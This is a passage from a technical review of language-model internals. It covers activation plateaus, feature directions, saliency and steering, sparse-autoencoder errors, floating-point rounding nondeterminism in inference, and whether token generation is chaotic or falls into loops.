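Here u is a unit vector perpendicular to a, pointing in the direction under test. The rotation preserves length, so any difference in response comes from the direction. They usually rotated the last token's activation at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B and measured how far the residual stream moved at the second-to-last layer. They took the median over 30 five-token prompts.

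The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this movement reaches a threshold. For each pair of directions, the threshold is half the largest movement that the less responsive direction could produce. An earlier attempt to use a single threshold for all directions failed because some directions were up to about 70 times as responsive as others, measured by the change in next-token probabilities.

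They then rotated towards mixtures of the two directions and fitted a model in which the response depends on

w₁|v₁|ᵖ + w₂|v₂|ᵖ

where v₁ and v₂ are the perturbation's components along the two directions, and w₁ and w₂ allow for different sensitivities. If p = 2, this is a weighted squared length, and an even mixture breaks the plateau at the same size as either direction alone, once the sensitivities are equalized. If p is larger, the mixture has to go further, by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p). The factor approaches √2, or 41% further, when the model responds only to the larger component.

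They built 33 candidate features by subtracting average activations for matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". These contrastive directions covered 14 concepts, ten natural languages and nine programming languages. They also tested directions from MELBO, a method that searches for perturbations with a large effect, and from a sparse autoencoder, which learns a long list of directions and describes each activation as a sum of a few of them. For comparison, they used random directions and principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. They built their strictest baseline in the same way as the contrastive directions, but from randomly paired activations. The last column below converts each median exponent into the extra distance an even mixture needs.

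| Directions | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p | Extra distance for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Randomly paired activations | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 | −0.5% |

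The effect is consistent but small. For contrastive directions, the mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across six models and many changes to the method, including different layers, thresholds and ways of measuring the response. Rotating the contrastive directions towards random ones lowered the exponent steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. Even so, a typical mixture needed to go only about 5% further than a single direction.

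The true effect may be larger, because the candidates only approximate whatever features the model uses. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked this in a two-layer toy network with known features. The exponent was 3 to 3.4 along the true features, or about 12% to 15% further for an even mixture. It dropped to 2.3 to 2.6 when the test directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true features.

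An exponent above 2 matters for the theory even if the effect is small. With p = 2, the response depends on a matrix that has no more nonzero eigenvalues than the residual stream has dimensions, so it can't favour more separate feature directions than that over their mixtures. But an exponent above 2 isn't enough to identify a feature, because preliminary searches for the directions with the highest exponents found ones that didn't otherwise behave like features.

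Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that plateaus may also arise because activations lie near a curved, lower-dimensional surface and the model moves small deviations back onto it. A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's original post argued that a model that predicts correctly and represents features as directions would produce their results even without superposition. The newer experiment is better evidence for privileged directions than the original plateaus were, but it doesn't establish why the model has them.

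### A plateau is not perfectly flat

Plateaus are compatible with the proportional response to very small perturbations that *Chaos in reason* measured, because a proportional response only requires a constant slope, which can be small. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found that the final layer's output changed roughly linearly before the jump, with a slope that varied from case to case.

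Suppose the output covers 8% of the distance from A's output to B's during the first 40% of a blend, 84% during the next 20%, and the last 8% during the rest. On this scale the slope is 0.2 on each plateau and 4.2 at the border. Near A, halving a perturbation halves its effect, even though A lies on a plateau. (Rounding can also make a program's output exactly constant over a tiny range, but that is a separate effect.)

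The choice of measure can make a plateau look flatter than it is. Many of these studies use KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and grows roughly with the square of a small change. If two tokens have equal logits, raising one by 0.1 gives a KL divergence of about 0.00125, and raising it by 1 gives about 0.12, nearly a hundred times as much. Giglemiani and colleagues found that KL divergence produced a step-like curve even when they perturbed the last layer, where no later layers could create a plateau. Janiak and colleagues and the 2026 studies used distances between activations, which don't have this problem.

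### When a gradient is a poor explanation

A saliency map is a common way to explain an image classifier's decision. The simplest kind is the gradient of a class's score with respect to the input, displayed as an image in which pixels with larger slopes are brighter. In a ReLU network, this gradient is constant within a linear region and jumps at each crease between regions, so it describes the score only close to that input.

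The map can change completely while the score stays almost the same. Suppose the score is

5 + 0.5x₁ + 0.001 sin(1000x₂)

At x₂ = 0 the gradient is (0.5, 1), so the map marks x₂ as the more important input. At x₂ = 0.00157 the gradient is about (0.5, 0), so x₂ seems irrelevant, even though the score has risen by only 0.001. Averaging the gradient over a wider range of x₂ gives a slope near 0 in x₂, which is a better guide to the effect of larger changes.

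Curvature with respect to the input controls how much an attacker can change the gradient, and explanations based on it, while barely changing the score. If g is the gradient and K is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input, a small input change δ changes the score by about g·δ + ½δ·Kδ and the gradient by about Kδ. An attacker can choose δ at right angles to g, which makes the first term zero, and in a direction of high curvature. With a curvature of 1,000, a step of 0.001 changes the gradient by 1 but the score by only 0.0005.

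In *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2017), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou changed images slightly so that the classifier kept its label but the explanation highlighted different pixels. In *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame* (2019), Dombrowski and colleagues altered images to make the explanations resemble a chosen target while the network's output stayed nearly constant. They traced the problem to curvature and reduced it by replacing ReLUs with a smoother function. A ReLU network has zero curvature almost everywhere, but its many creases can act like curvature over a short distance, and the smoother function softens them.

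Explanations can be unstable for reasons other than roughness. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans and colleagues (2017) added a constant to every input and adjusted the network to cancel it. The predictions stayed the same, but several explanation methods gave different results. The response surface had shifted without changing shape, so the differences came from how those methods used the input values.

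### Swapping and steering activations

On a plateau, by contrast, a gradient can be stable and still miss a large effect. Activation patching replaces an activation from one prompt with the corresponding activation from another to test whether that activation affects the answer. In the example with slopes of 0.2 and 4.2, the gradient at A predicts that a full replacement will move the output 20% of the way to B's output, but the replacement moves it all the way. A small perturbation with little effect is therefore weak evidence that an activation doesn't matter.

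Plateaus also affect steering, which adds a vector to activations to change a model's behaviour. A vector that is too short leaves the activation on its original plateau, and one that is too long can overshoot the intended region. Finlayson and colleagues tested this in Llama 3 8B Instruct with a direction that separates refusals from ordinary answers. Moving only the first token of a response into the refusal region made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue.

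They also steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. Their adaptive method chose a strength for each token that placed its activation at the slowest-changing point of the neighbouring region. They compared it with one fixed strength tuned on 1,000 examples and with an "oracle" that searched for the best strength for each token. These are the shares of 10,000 tokens from each source for which the most probable next token was still not Chinese (excluding tokens that belong to no particular language):

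| Steering strength | English Wikipedia | Other web text |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 17.2% | 18.7% |
| Fixed, tuned on Wikipedia | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| Oracle | 4.4% | 3.9% |

The adaptive method closed about 9% of the gap between tuned steering and the oracle on Wikipedia, and 37% on the other text. This suggests the regions affect what the model does, since their geometry alone gave a useful steering strength. But most of the gap on Wikipedia remained, so the slowest-changing point is often not the best target.

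Later layers can also weaken a steering vector. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that after an injection, the component along the injected vector shrank exponentially from layer to layer, which is direct evidence of damping. The residual stream's direction also gradually returned towards its original course, but that could happen without damping, because the stream grows while the injected vector stays the same size. A steering experiment may therefore fail because later layers suppress the direction, even if the direction is meaningful.

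### How harmful are sparse-autoencoder errors?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) never reconstructs an activation perfectly. Researchers often test an SAE by replacing the original activation with the reconstruction and measuring how much the model's predictions change. In early tests, SAE errors changed the predictions much more than random errors of the same length, which suggested that the reconstructions were missing something important.

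Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, replied that random errors are a poor baseline. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random error falls mostly in directions that matter little. They therefore built errors from the difference between two other activations, either real or artificial with the same correlations. On about 2 million tokens, these errors generally did about as much harm as SAE errors of the same length. The match was close at layer 6 but varied considerably between layers, so this result resolves much, but not all, of the original puzzle.

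Lee and Heimersheim also found a flaw in some of the early evidence for sensitive directions. Moving from one activation towards another subtracts part of the original activation, and this subtraction has a large effect of its own. Heimersheim later added a note to the 2024 post expressing less confidence in that result. The rotations in the 2026 study avoid the flaw because rotating by a given angle removes the same amount of the original activation in every direction.

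Much of an SAE's error is systematic, which is another reason not to compare it with random noise. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length.

Giglemiani and colleagues tested whether SAE directions are enough to build a realistic activation. They replaced the directions in a real activation with others that were active about equally often and had similar angles between them. When they moved a real activation towards one of these artificial ones, the output jumped after an average distance of about 22, close to the 21 for a real target and less than the 26 for a random one. But the plateaus around the artificial activations were much weaker than those around real ones, and SAE reconstruction error explained little of this difference. A list of active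 directions and their strengths therefore leaves out something that affects the model's response, perhaps which directions normally occur together.

Plateaus can also make a reconstruction look better than it is, because an error that stays on the plateau has little effect on the output. Lee and Heimersheim tested two kinds of SAE trained to preserve the model's predictions instead of the activation itself. One kind was also trained to preserve the activations in later layers. Moving along the SAEs' error directions had little effect up to a length of about 50, and then the effect rose sharply. For comparison, the average distance between two real activations was 82. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs whose directions could move only slightly from their starting values sometimes matched or beat fully trained ones when reconstructions replaced the model's activations.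 A reconstruction that preserves the output is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has found the features the model uses.

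## Can rounding errors alone change a language model's output?

Rounding errors can change a language model's output even when the prompt, the weights and the decoding rule stay the same. This happens mainly when two candidate tokens have almost equal scores. The function f(x; w) gives one exact set of scores for each prompt, but the program that computes it rounds at nearly every step. The resulting errors depend on the number format, the hardware and often the other requests the server is handling.

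### What rounding does to nearly equal scores

A floating-point format has a fixed number of significant binary digits, so the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format with 7 binary digits after the leading one. Between 16 and 32, BF16 has 2⁷ = 128 steps, each 0.125 wide.

Suppose two tokens have exact logits of 20.05 and 20.01. The nearest BF16 numbers are 20.0 and 20.125, and both logits are closer to 20.0. Formats with more digits keep them apart:

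| Format | Digits after the leading one | Spacing between 16 and 32 | 20.05 becomes | 20.01 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7 | 0.125 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| FP16 | 10 | 0.0156 | 20.0469 | 20.0156 |
| FP32 | 23 | 0.0000019 | 20.05000 | 20.01000 |

With exact arithmetic, greedy decoding would choose the first token. In BF16 the two tokens tie, so the program picks one by an arbitrary rule, such as taking the token with the lower vocabulary index. The rule may give the same result every time, but it does not depend on which logit was higher before rounding.

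The top two logits are often exactly tied where outputs diverge. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in BF16 and FP16 on the same GPU. TinyLlama-1.1B, a small model, wrote different text in the two formats for 59 of 100 maths problems. In 30 of these 59, the top two logits were exactly tied in BF16 where the texts first differed. In problems where the texts agreed, the top logit typically exceeded the second by several units. Across six models and several tasks, between 49% and 100% of prompts gave different text in the two formats.

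Du and colleagues also give the exact condition for a flip. Suppose token 1 has the highest logit, and a change of format adds an error eᵢ to each logit zᵢ. Token 2 overtakes token 1 when

e₂ − e₁ > z₁ − z₂

The right-hand side is the margin if token 2 is the runner-up. In TinyLlama, a typical logit changed by about 0.026, so rounding would typically flip the token only when the margin was small. The accumulated error in the hidden activations was about the same size whether or not the token flipped. As with changes to the input, a flip may therefore be better evidence of a small margin than of strong error amplification by the network.

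### Why the order of addition changes

Rounding also makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition, so in floating-point arithmetic (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. Just above 1, BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. Adding 0.0016 to 1 gives 1.0016, which rounds to 1, and then adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds to 1. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that spacing, so adding 1 then gives a sum that rounds up to 1.0078.

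Matrix multiplication, attention and normalization all add up long lists of numbers. A GPU could add 1,000 numbers on one core, or give 250 to each of four cores and then combine the subtotals. Which is faster depends on how much other work the cores have. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and *CoRun* (2026) describes how the batch's shape can affect the number and size of the pieces into which the GPU splits a sum. One user's requests can therefore change the rounding errors in another user's answer. The type and number of GPUs can also change the order of the additions.

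Users see different outputs for the same prompt because the batch it is processed in changes with the server's load. A server that receives the same batch twice gives the same output twice. A common explanation is instead that parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order and the GPU adds their results as they arrive. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that this is rarely the cause, because the operations that compute a language model's output typically don't add numbers in order of arrival. In its test, 1,000 repetitions of the same matrix multiplication gave exactly the same bits.

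The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

A different batch doesn't always change the text. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes running one prompt on Qwen3-8B in five settings. Batches of 32 and 128 gave the same text as running the prompt alone, but in a batch of 8 identical prompts, the text differed from token 58 onwards. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) used a larger sample in *Detent* and found that changing only the load changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems (2.5%).

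### How much accuracy and length vary

Yuan and colleagues tested two reasoning models and two ordinary chat models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on five maths and programming benchmarks. They ran every model with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. These are the results for one model of each kind on two maths benchmarks:

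| Model | Measure | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | AIME'24 accuracy, standard deviation | 9.2 points | 5.7 | 0 |
| | AIME'24 answer length, average standard deviation | 9,190 tokens | 5,990 | 0 |
| | MATH500 accuracy, standard deviation | 1.0 points | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| | MATH500 problems with differing text | 99.6% | 86.0% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (chat) | AIME'24 accuracy, standard deviation | 1.7 points | 0 | 0 |
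| | AIME'24 answer length, average standard deviation | 211 tokens | 48 | 0 |
| | MATH500 accuracy, standard deviation | 0.8 points | 0.4 | 0 |
| | MATH500 problems with differing text | 90.2% | 37.6% | 1.8% |

The 9.2-point figure comes from AIME'24, which has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. Much of the variation came from the setup with four L40S GPUs, where changing the batch size gave a standard deviation of 13.5 points, compared with 3.3 to 5.8 points in the other three setups. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the text of nearly every response differed somewhere in BF16, but accuracy varied by only about a point. Different texts often reach the same answer, and answers that become right partly offset those that become wrong.

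The reasoning models' answers varied far more in length. These models write much longer answers, which creates more chances for a near-tie in probability between the top two tokens, and Yuan and colleagues found that such near-ties occurred often in these models.

One remedy, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 but converts each one to FP32 just before use, so all the arithmetic happens in FP32. It needs 34% less memory than storing everything in FP32. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. Rounding errors remain but are so small that they rarely exceed a margin.

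Du and colleagues tested a fix for differences between formats that needs less computation. It recomputes the final logits in FP32 only when the margin is below 0.001, which happened at about 1% of steps. For TinyLlama, this raised the share of maths problems with identical text from 41% to 63%, with less than 4% extra delay. It stopped helping at a batch size of 8, where errors from earlier layers mattered more.

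### Similar errors in models of different sizes

Comparing output texts reveals a rounding error only if it changes a token. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the token probabilities instead. They ran four models in BF16 on four types of GPU, repeating each configuration 50 times with other prompts running alongside. The probabilities varied noticeably when they were between about 0.1 and 0.9, but very little when close to 0 or 1.

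Softmax explains this pattern, since the logits varied by similar amounts throughout. With two candidate tokens, raising the first token's logit by 0.1 moves that token's probability from 50% to 52.5%, but from 99% to only 99.1%. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) also found that switching the software that runs a model shifted the probabilities while the chosen tokens were still identical.

The variation was similar for all four models, and for versions of Gemma3 from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues therefore suggest that models differ in reproducibility mainly because some have more near-ties or write longer answers. If amplification by the network were the main factor, we might expect the variation to differ more between models.

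The effect of batch size is less clear. Fu and colleagues repeated runs at a given batch size and found more variation with larger batches. Yuan and colleagues found less variation with larger batches, but they held the batch size fixed and changed the hardware. Neither result supports a general rule that small or large batches give more stable outputs.

### What a fixed order costs

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is a set of batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a GPU program for one operation, and a batch-invariant one adds each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. An ordinary attention kernel might divide 1,000 stored tokens into four pieces of 250 or two of 500, depending on how many cores are free. A batch-invariant kernel fixes the piece size, for example at 256, so the same tokens are always divided into three pieces of 256 and a last piece of 232. With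 these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

The fixed order made the server slower. Generating 1,000 short answers with Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds with the usual kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement to attention. Matrix multiplication alone lost about 20% of its speed. One user can also slow down everyone else. In *LLM-42* (2026), when one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a reproducible answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and total output fell by 56%.

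Newer methods have removed most of this slowdown. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that outputs vary with the batch because software chooses between kernels according to the batch. Detent fixes those choices in advance. On Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings, while the deterministic modes of two widely used serving programs took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long.

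*DiFR* (2025) describes two limits of batch-invariant kernels. The kernels give identical results only on the same hardware and software. And in some mixture-of-experts models, each expert accepts a limited number of tokens, so one user's tokens can displace another's, and the output would depend on the batch even with exact arithmetic.

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* against making identical outputs the default goal. They point out that a language model defines a probability distribution over texts, and that a single reproducible answer hides rare failures and alternative lines of reasoning. They would prefer stable distributions and stable meanings. This is a good argument against judging a model by one greedy answer, but a weak one against batch-invariant kernels, which also work with random sampling. Detent reproduces a sampled text exactly if the random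 seed was recorded, and a new seed still gives a new sample.

### Three regimes of very small perturbations

In the studies so far, the rounding errors changed while the prompt stayed the same. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, instead made tiny changes to the prompt's embedding and measured how the final hidden state responded. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 100 prompts from each of two datasets, and GPT-OSS-20B on 10 from each, mostly in FP32. For a step of length ε in a direction v, they calculated

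D(ε, v) = ‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖ / ε

As ε shrinks, exact arithmetic would bring this number close to the slope of the response surface in that direction. In the actual program, Islam and colleagues found three regimes:

- In the constant regime, the perturbation is too small to survive rounding, and the output stays the same to the last bit. For example, FP32 numbers near 0.01 are about 10⁻⁹ apart, so adding 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.01 changes nothing. (An activation plateau is far wider and comes from what the model has learned.)
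- In the chaotic regime, the perturbation changes a few last digits, and rounding errors account for most of the change in the output. The response is about the same in every direction, including directions that the Jacobian hardly stretches at all.
- In the signal-dominated regime, the perturbation is large enough to outweigh the rounding errors. With ε = 0.1, the output responded most in the directions with the largest singular values, as the Jacobian predicts.

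They then moved the embedding along a line in tiny steps and divided each change in the output by the length of the step to get a slope. The median slope was 0 for both models and both datasets, but the means ranged from 2.6 × 10⁵ to 8.8 × 10⁶. Even so, the output stayed close to its starting value. Its largest drift was between 10⁻⁴ and 1.5 × 10⁻², and the average margin between the top two tokens barely changed.

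To test whether such small changes could matter, they adjusted the embedding of "The capital of France is" until the top two tokens had almost equal logits. They then mapped which token ranked first at about 40,000 points on a square 2 × 10⁻⁸ on a side. In three different planes, the maps looked like static. Neighbouring points had different top tokens 15% to 16% of the time, and each map had between 779 and 866 separate regions.

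### Does the roughness belong to the function or the program?

Islam and colleagues conclude that language models "operate at the boundary of numerical chaos", and they describe the maps as fractal. The evidence suggests that the extreme roughness at small scales comes from the arithmetic, not from the response surface itself. They also note that their measure describes the finite-precision program, not the ideal mathematical slope.

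Rounding can produce these numbers even when the true function isn't steep. Suppose the true function has a slope of 1, and we test it with 100 steps of length 10⁻¹⁰. Rounding makes the computed output switch between two values 10⁻⁴ apart on three of the steps and leaves it unchanged on the other 97. The median computed slope is 0. Each switch gives a slope of size 10⁻⁴/10⁻¹⁰ = 10⁶, so the mean size is 30,000. But the computed output never changes by more than 10⁻⁴, and smaller steps would only make the computed slopes larger.

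A mean in the millions requires switching back and forth, with jumps that mostly cancel or point in different directions. If rounding had only turned a steady rise into a staircase, the long flat stretches would offset the jumps, and the mean would still be about 1. We would expect the switching if each change in a last digit gave the later layers a new set of rounding errors.

Noise averaging supports this explanation. At the France prompt, the Jacobian's largest singular value is 615, so no direction has a slope above 615 at that point, but a single measurement with a small step gave more than 900. Islam and colleagues then added random noise of about 10⁻⁹ to the inputs and averaged the outputs over many passes before calculating the slope. The estimate fell to about 600 with 10 passes and stayed close to that with 100, within a few percent of the true value. The noise is needed because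 repeating the same computation would normally repeat the same error. Slightly different inputs round differently, so averaging their outputs partly cancels the errors.

Averaging alone can't show whether the roughness comes from rounding, because it would also smooth out any real bumps narrower than the noise. But the scale of the roughness depended on the number format, while real bumps in the function would stay the same size across formats. The same regimes appeared at larger perturbations in BF16 and at much smaller ones in FP64, which has 52 binary digits after the leading 1.

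The decision maps also fit this explanation. One of the planes includes a direction with a singular value of about 3 × 10⁻⁹. Moving 10⁻⁸ in that direction should change the final hidden state by only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is far too little to show up in FP32. Over such a small square, the function's decision boundary should be close to a straight line, so hundreds of separate regions almost certainly come from rounding.

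The smallest perturbation that changed the output was usually around 10⁻¹⁰ across all 4,096 singular directions, although the singular values ranged from 615 to almost zero. In one plane it varied from 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ to 7.0 × 10⁻¹¹, depending on the direction. The largest value is about four times the smallest, although the paper's text describes the range as four orders of magnitude.

The function's slope still affects how much damage rounding does. *Induced Numerical Instability* (2026) separates the two effects for a function with Lipschitz constant L, when the program rounds the input and the result with relative error ε:

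error ≤ L·ε‖x‖ + ε‖f(x)‖, plus much smaller terms

The first term is the rounding of the input, which a steep function magnifies. The second is the rounding of the result, which occurs even if the function is flat. Later layers can amplify both errors, which may grow further when a model's output feeds back into its input. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* studied such loops and found that rounding differences grew along chaotic runs and generally shrank near repeating cycles.

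Islam and colleagues also suggest that numerical instability explains many failures in systems of cooperating AI agents. They cite earlier reports that 23% of tasks failed to converge in one such system and that 31% of planning tasks gave non-reproducible outputs in another. But their experiments include no agents, so they didn't test this. In their proposed mechanism, agents on different hardware exchange embeddings. Agents that exchange ordinary text pass on only the chosen tokens, so a rounding error can reach the next agent only if it changes one of those tokens. Testing their suggestion would require running the same agents with and without batch-invariant kernels and comparing the failure rates.

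## How does a small difference grow into a different answer?

A rounding error that changes one token also changes the model's input at every later step. At each step, the model processes the text so far, picks a token and appends it. Suppose two runs of the same prompt differ slightly in their arithmetic. As long as both pick the same token, its embedding enters both runs as identical numbers. The difference survives only in the vectors stored for earlier positions, which attention uses at every later step. Then the runs reach a near-tie between two tokens, the small difference makes them pick different ones, and each run continues from a different text.

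Rare flips add up over a long answer. If each token has a 0.1% chance of flipping and the flips are independent, the chance of at least one flip in 1,000 tokens is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. For 100 tokens the chance is about 10%, and for 10,000 it is almost 100%. But near-ties are more common in some answers than in others, so one rate doesn't fit every answer. If half of all answers had a 0.2% chance per token and the other half had none, the average would still be 0.1%, but only about 43% of 1,000-token answers would diverge.

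### Nearly identical runs of one reasoning model

*Chaos in reason* tracked pairs of runs in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the small reasoning model whose layer Jacobians it also measured. The researchers added a random vector of length 0.00035 or 0.0004 to the embeddings of a prompt, such as a request for a technical review of interstellar propulsion. They used greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling, and measured the distance between the two runs' hidden states as the answers grew longer.

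About 90% of the pairs followed the same pattern. At first both runs picked the same tokens, and the distance between their hidden states stayed small or shrank. Once a token differed, the distance rose quickly and soon levelled off.

In a chaotic system, a small distance d₀ grows on average like d₀e^(λt) over t steps, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. The measured curves generally fitted this formula poorly because the growth came in jumps. The fitted exponent could be negative if the fit stopped before the first jump, but would be positive if it included the jump. The paper therefore also used the first-divergence time, the number of tokens generated before two runs first pick different tokens. This time varied widely between pairs of runs.

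The paper puts the rounding error of its 16-bit arithmetic at about 0.0005 and says that a perturbation must exceed this to be distinguishable, but both of its perturbations were smaller. Some of the divergence may therefore come from rounding errors that the perturbation triggered rather than from the slope of the response surface, though in either case a tiny numerical difference was enough to change the text.

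A further test limited attention to the last w tokens. With w = 1, the runs never separated. With slightly larger windows they separated almost at once, with intermediate windows they stayed together, and with large windows they separated after a delay. Each layer can carry information forward by at most w − 1 positions, so the model's 28 layers can carry it forward by at most 28(w − 1). With w = 16, for example, once two runs have produced the same 421 tokens, the perturbed prompt can no longer affect the next token, and the runs must stay identical.

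This test shows that attention carries the difference. *Chaos in reason* takes it as evidence that attention carries chaotic growth, but the test also suggests that the difference lasts because the perturbed prompt stays in the context, which isn't the same as growing from one token to the next.

### Is "chaos" the right word?

In *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Li, Leng and colleagues (2025) had already called language models chaotic, based on different evidence. They defined a "quasi-Lyapunov exponent" for generation but measured only the version that compares layers. In a 40-layer Qwen model reading "Cats are animals", they changed one number in a layer's output by 0.01 or 1%. They counted each number in the next layer's output as divergent if it moved by more than the original change. Divergence was much more common in deep layers than in shallow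 ones, which were mostly convergent.

Checking each number separately can miss growth in the vector as a whole. If a change of 0.01 moved each of the 5,120 numbers in the next layer's vector by 0.005, every number would count as convergent, but the vector would have moved about 36 times as far as the original change. And growth across layers doesn't show that differences grow from token to token. Li and colleagues also set the smallest 5% of activations in every layer to zero, which cut accuracy on 11,528 Chinese multiple-choice questions by more than 20%. This drop, too, is weak evidence of chaos, because zeroing activations alters the computation at every layer instead of slightly changing its starting point.

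Varying the size of the perturbation gives a better test. If differences grow exponentially with λ = 0.1 per token, a perturbation 65,536 times smaller needs only ln(65,536)/0.1, or about 110, more tokens to reach the same size. If the difference instead stays about the same size until a near-tie occurs, the smaller perturbation would change the token chosen at about 65,536 times fewer near-ties, and most answers would end before it changed any.

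Switching from BF16 to FP32 makes the rounding steps smaller by exactly this factor. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, a reasoning model's text differed on 99.6% of MATH500 problems in BF16 but only 5.8% in FP32. Such a low figure in FP32 is hard to reconcile with exponential growth at anything like this rate, because reasoning models' answers are usually much longer than 110 tokens. But 5.8% is still more divergence than the near-tie account predicts, so the actual behavior may lie between the two accounts.

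Horváth (2026), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Long-Horizon Generative Models*, calculated something like a Lyapunov exponent for generated text and got negative values. The tests covered nine models, 1,000 prompts and temperatures from 0 to 1.5. Horváth randomly swapped two tokens in each prompt, generated 1,000 tokens, and compared hidden states scaled to length 1. Runs from entirely different prompts also became more alike at first, then stayed at a roughly constant distance. For Qwen2.5-3B at medium temperatures, the fitted rule for the average distance d between such runs, updated every ten tokens, was

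next d ≈ 0.33d + 0.47

Starting from 1, the distance falls to 0.80, 0.73 and 0.71, and settles at 0.70.

The negative exponent doesn't rule out sensitivity to small differences. Taken literally, the fitted rule moves two almost identical runs to a distance of 0.47 in one update. The exponent is also negative partly because the calculation subtracts the fitted constant, here 0.47, from each distance before comparing it with the previous one. If the distance stays at 0.70, the calculation gives ln(0.23/0.70), or about −1.1, even though the distance isn't shrinking. Horváth cautions that the exponent's agreement with the fitted rule is partly built in.

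The evidence of chaos is much better in a modified system. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* studied a loop in which the model reads an average embedding instead of a chosen token, so two states can be arbitrarily close. At some settings, nearby states separated exponentially in all three model families tested. In the smallest model, changing only how requests were grouped into batches changed the text of 173 of 192 chaotic loops, but only 7 of 192 loops that had settled into a cycle. The paper cautions that ordinary generation with a growing context is a different system.

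The evidence supports calling generation sensitive to small differences, but not yet calling it chaotic. Ordinary generation doesn't fit the definition of chaos well. A Lyapunov exponent describes how arbitrarily small differences grow over unlimited time, but two different texts differ by at least one token, and every run ends. Farid points out that the context also grows with each token, so the model never returns to an earlier state, and lists the exponent for generation as still unmeasured. If the window is fixed, however, a model using greedy decoding must eventually repeat itself, because there are only finitely many texts of that length. This could take a very long time, since the number of possible texts for a window of 3,096 tokens has about 16,000 digits.

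### Runs that fall into a loop

Generation can also become insensitive to small differences. With greedy decoding or at low temperature, language models sometimes repeat the same passage until they reach the token limit. Farid used greedy decoding to generate 320 tokens from each of 40 prompts with two small, older models, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M. For each model, 37 of the 40 runs ended in a loop, typically 22 or 23 tokens long.

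Sampling can break a loop by picking a different token. Suppose the logit of the token that continues the loop exceeds its closest rival's by a gap Δ. If these are the only two candidates, softmax gives the rival a probability of 1/(1 + e^(Δ/T)), which at low temperature is approximately

e^(−Δ/T)

With a gap of 3.6, the chance of escape is about 3% per token at T = 1, 0.07% at T = 0.5 and six in a million at T = 0.3. The Arrhenius law, which physicists use for a particle escaping from a well, has the same form, with the well's depth in place of the gap.

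The formula follows almost directly from softmax, so the change in the gap is more informative. Each repetition adds another copy of the passage to the text, and the model assigns a higher probability to repeating it again. In GPT-2, the smallest gap in each cycle had a median of 0.36 in the second cycle, 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. In most loops the gap then levelled off, at a median of about 4.2. Escape therefore remains possible when the model samples from the full distribution, but the text may end first. At T = 0.3, 68% of GPT-2's 200-token samples ended in a loop, compared with 27% at T = 0.5 and none at T = 0.9.

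Loops were harder to break in larger models. From Pythia-70M to Pythia-1B, the median final gap rose from 3.0 to 4.8, and the temperature at which half of the loops would break within 16 cycles rose from 0.43 to 0.64.

A small perturbation has no visible effect inside an established loop, so two runs in the same loop would go on writing the same text. Du and colleagues found that changing the number format typically moved a logit in TinyLlama by about 0.026, far less than a gap of 3.6.

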